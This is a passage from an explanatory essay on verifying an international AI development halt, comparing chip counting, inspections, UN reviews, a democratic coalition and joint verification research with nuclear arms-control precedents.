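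A hidden group of 1,000 chips would take three years to complete a frontier training run, so it is less alarming at first. But if training methods kept improving threefold each year, after four years the same chips could match today's frontier run in about two weeks. Counting chips can therefore stay effective for long only if the restrictions on research also work.

### Access that governments and companies might refuse

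Research is much harder to inspect than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for foreign officials to interview many of them. But the draft lets a researcher's own government supervise the interview, and a Chinese scientist is unlikely to describe a secret programme with a Chinese official in the room. The draft also promises whistleblowers protection and asylum, which would help little if they could not leave the country or contact anyone outside it.

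The draft allows less intrusive checks at military data centres, because armies and intelligence agencies in either country would resist foreign inspectors. This leaves another gap, since a government planning to cheat would choose one of these sites.

Inspections could also expose the secrets of companies in open countries. For any training run that needs approval, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data away, but they could still remember a valuable method. American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty for similar reasons, and AI companies could also challenge inspections in court.

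An autocracy could ban AI research by decree, but outsiders would struggle to confirm that the research had stopped. Violations would be easier to detect in the United States, where employees and journalists can expose them, but the ban might be harder to enact there. American courts have never settled whether the government can automatically classify dangerous nuclear information that private citizens produce, and a ban on publishing AI research would raise the same free speech question.

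The voting rules weaken verification further. Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council must approve inspections by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of itself. The Baruch Plan would have ruled out such vetoes. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's intelligence services, which would receive all the information the technical staff collected. A veto would itself be a warning, but the other side would have to decide how to respond without proof of a violation.

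Some people fear that governments could become more authoritarian by keeping track of chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, one to ten people might control a superintelligent system, which would be worse. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and somebody can control it. Otherwise, people would accept more surveillance to avoid a danger that might never have arisen.

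### Reviews under the United Nations

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes a UN platform that would include every country from the start. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work. The platform would set standards, share warnings and review whether members keep their commitments. Binding conventions might follow.

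The proposal models its reviews on existing ones. WTO members regularly question one another about their trade policies, and parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety review one another's reports on their power stations. The proposal also draws on the IAEA's compliance checks, but it doesn't explain who could enter an AI laboratory or what would happen if a government refused. A country that broke its commitments would mainly damage its reputation. For emergencies, the proposal suggests procedures for suspending risky experiments, withdrawing models and freezing funds, but the governments concerned would have to cooperate.

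The framework treats all states as sovereign equals and assumes that governments with very different political systems want AI to be safe and care what others think of them. It attributes a loss of trust to export controls and exclusive groups of states, which is close to the Chinese government's position. Reputation can matter to an autocracy, as the CFC-11 case suggests, but a government that expected a military advantage from AI would probably accept some damage to its reputation.

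The World Internet Conference also presents the WTO's dispute settlement system as a model, but that system has lacked a working appeals body since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The case for the UN is that countries are more likely to accept rules they helped write, and only the UN already includes nearly all countries. This makes it a good place to agree on common definitions and help poorer countries, but the framework gives the United States and China no strong reason to restrain themselves.

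### A democratic coalition or an inclusive agreement

Supporters of a coalition argue that democracies can agree on stricter rules among themselves and that a clear lead would give them time to make AI safe. This argument depends on how long the lead is. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A coalition with a six-month lead could spend at most six months on extra caution before losing it. If making AI safe takes ten years, the coalition needs a much longer lead or an agreement with China.

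Better chip controls might lengthen the lead, but they might also convince China's leaders that the coalition intends to dominate them. Belfield warns that a state that cannot win the race might respond with cyberattacks, blockades or threats of military strikes. Amodei argues that letting autocracies set the terms for powerful AI would be worse. Scher and colleagues think it hardly matters who builds superintelligence first if nobody can control it, and the physicist Max Tegmark made the same objection to the entente in 2024. The disagreement is partly about how hard AI is to control, and comparing political systems cannot settle that question.

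An inclusive agreement, by contrast, would give democracies no protection if China cheated successfully, and a secret Chinese project might be harder to expose than an American one. Autocracies have secretly violated arms control agreements, but the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles when inspectors could watch. The success of an inclusive agreement therefore depends largely on whether AI verification can become as good as missile verification. Rival states have not yet tried AI verification with each other.

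The two approaches can be combined. Belfield suggests that an allied partnership could later share edited risk assessments with its adversaries and let them verify that it was keeping its promises. The order of these steps would matter, as it did for the Baruch Plan. China would have little reason to accept permanent limits from a coalition that was already far ahead, but it might accept limits that applied equally to both sides. A coalition is enough for common test methods or protection against theft. A lasting limit on the most capable systems needs China's consent unless the coalition can keep China from building them.

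### Technical work that rivals can share

Governments could develop ways to verify compliance with an agreement before they decide whether to sign one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers the risks that such work might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or let a partner plant a hidden flaw in shared equipment.

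These risks vary with the subject. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research but also made the models more useful. Tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may reveal what a government knows about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues find verification methods and shared protocols (agreed technical procedures) better suited to cooperation. A tool that proves what a chip has done adds little to a model's abilities, and both sides have to understand the tool before either will trust it. The study mainly covers risks, so it doesn't establish which joint projects would achieve the most.

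Researchers in China and the United States write more AI papers together than researchers in any other two countries, although their governments cooperate much less. Governments have also shared safety technology with enemies. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

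Joint work on verification once helped bring a stalled treaty into force. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States put off ratification for years, largely because it doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The governments then agreed on stricter checks, and the treaty took effect in 1990.
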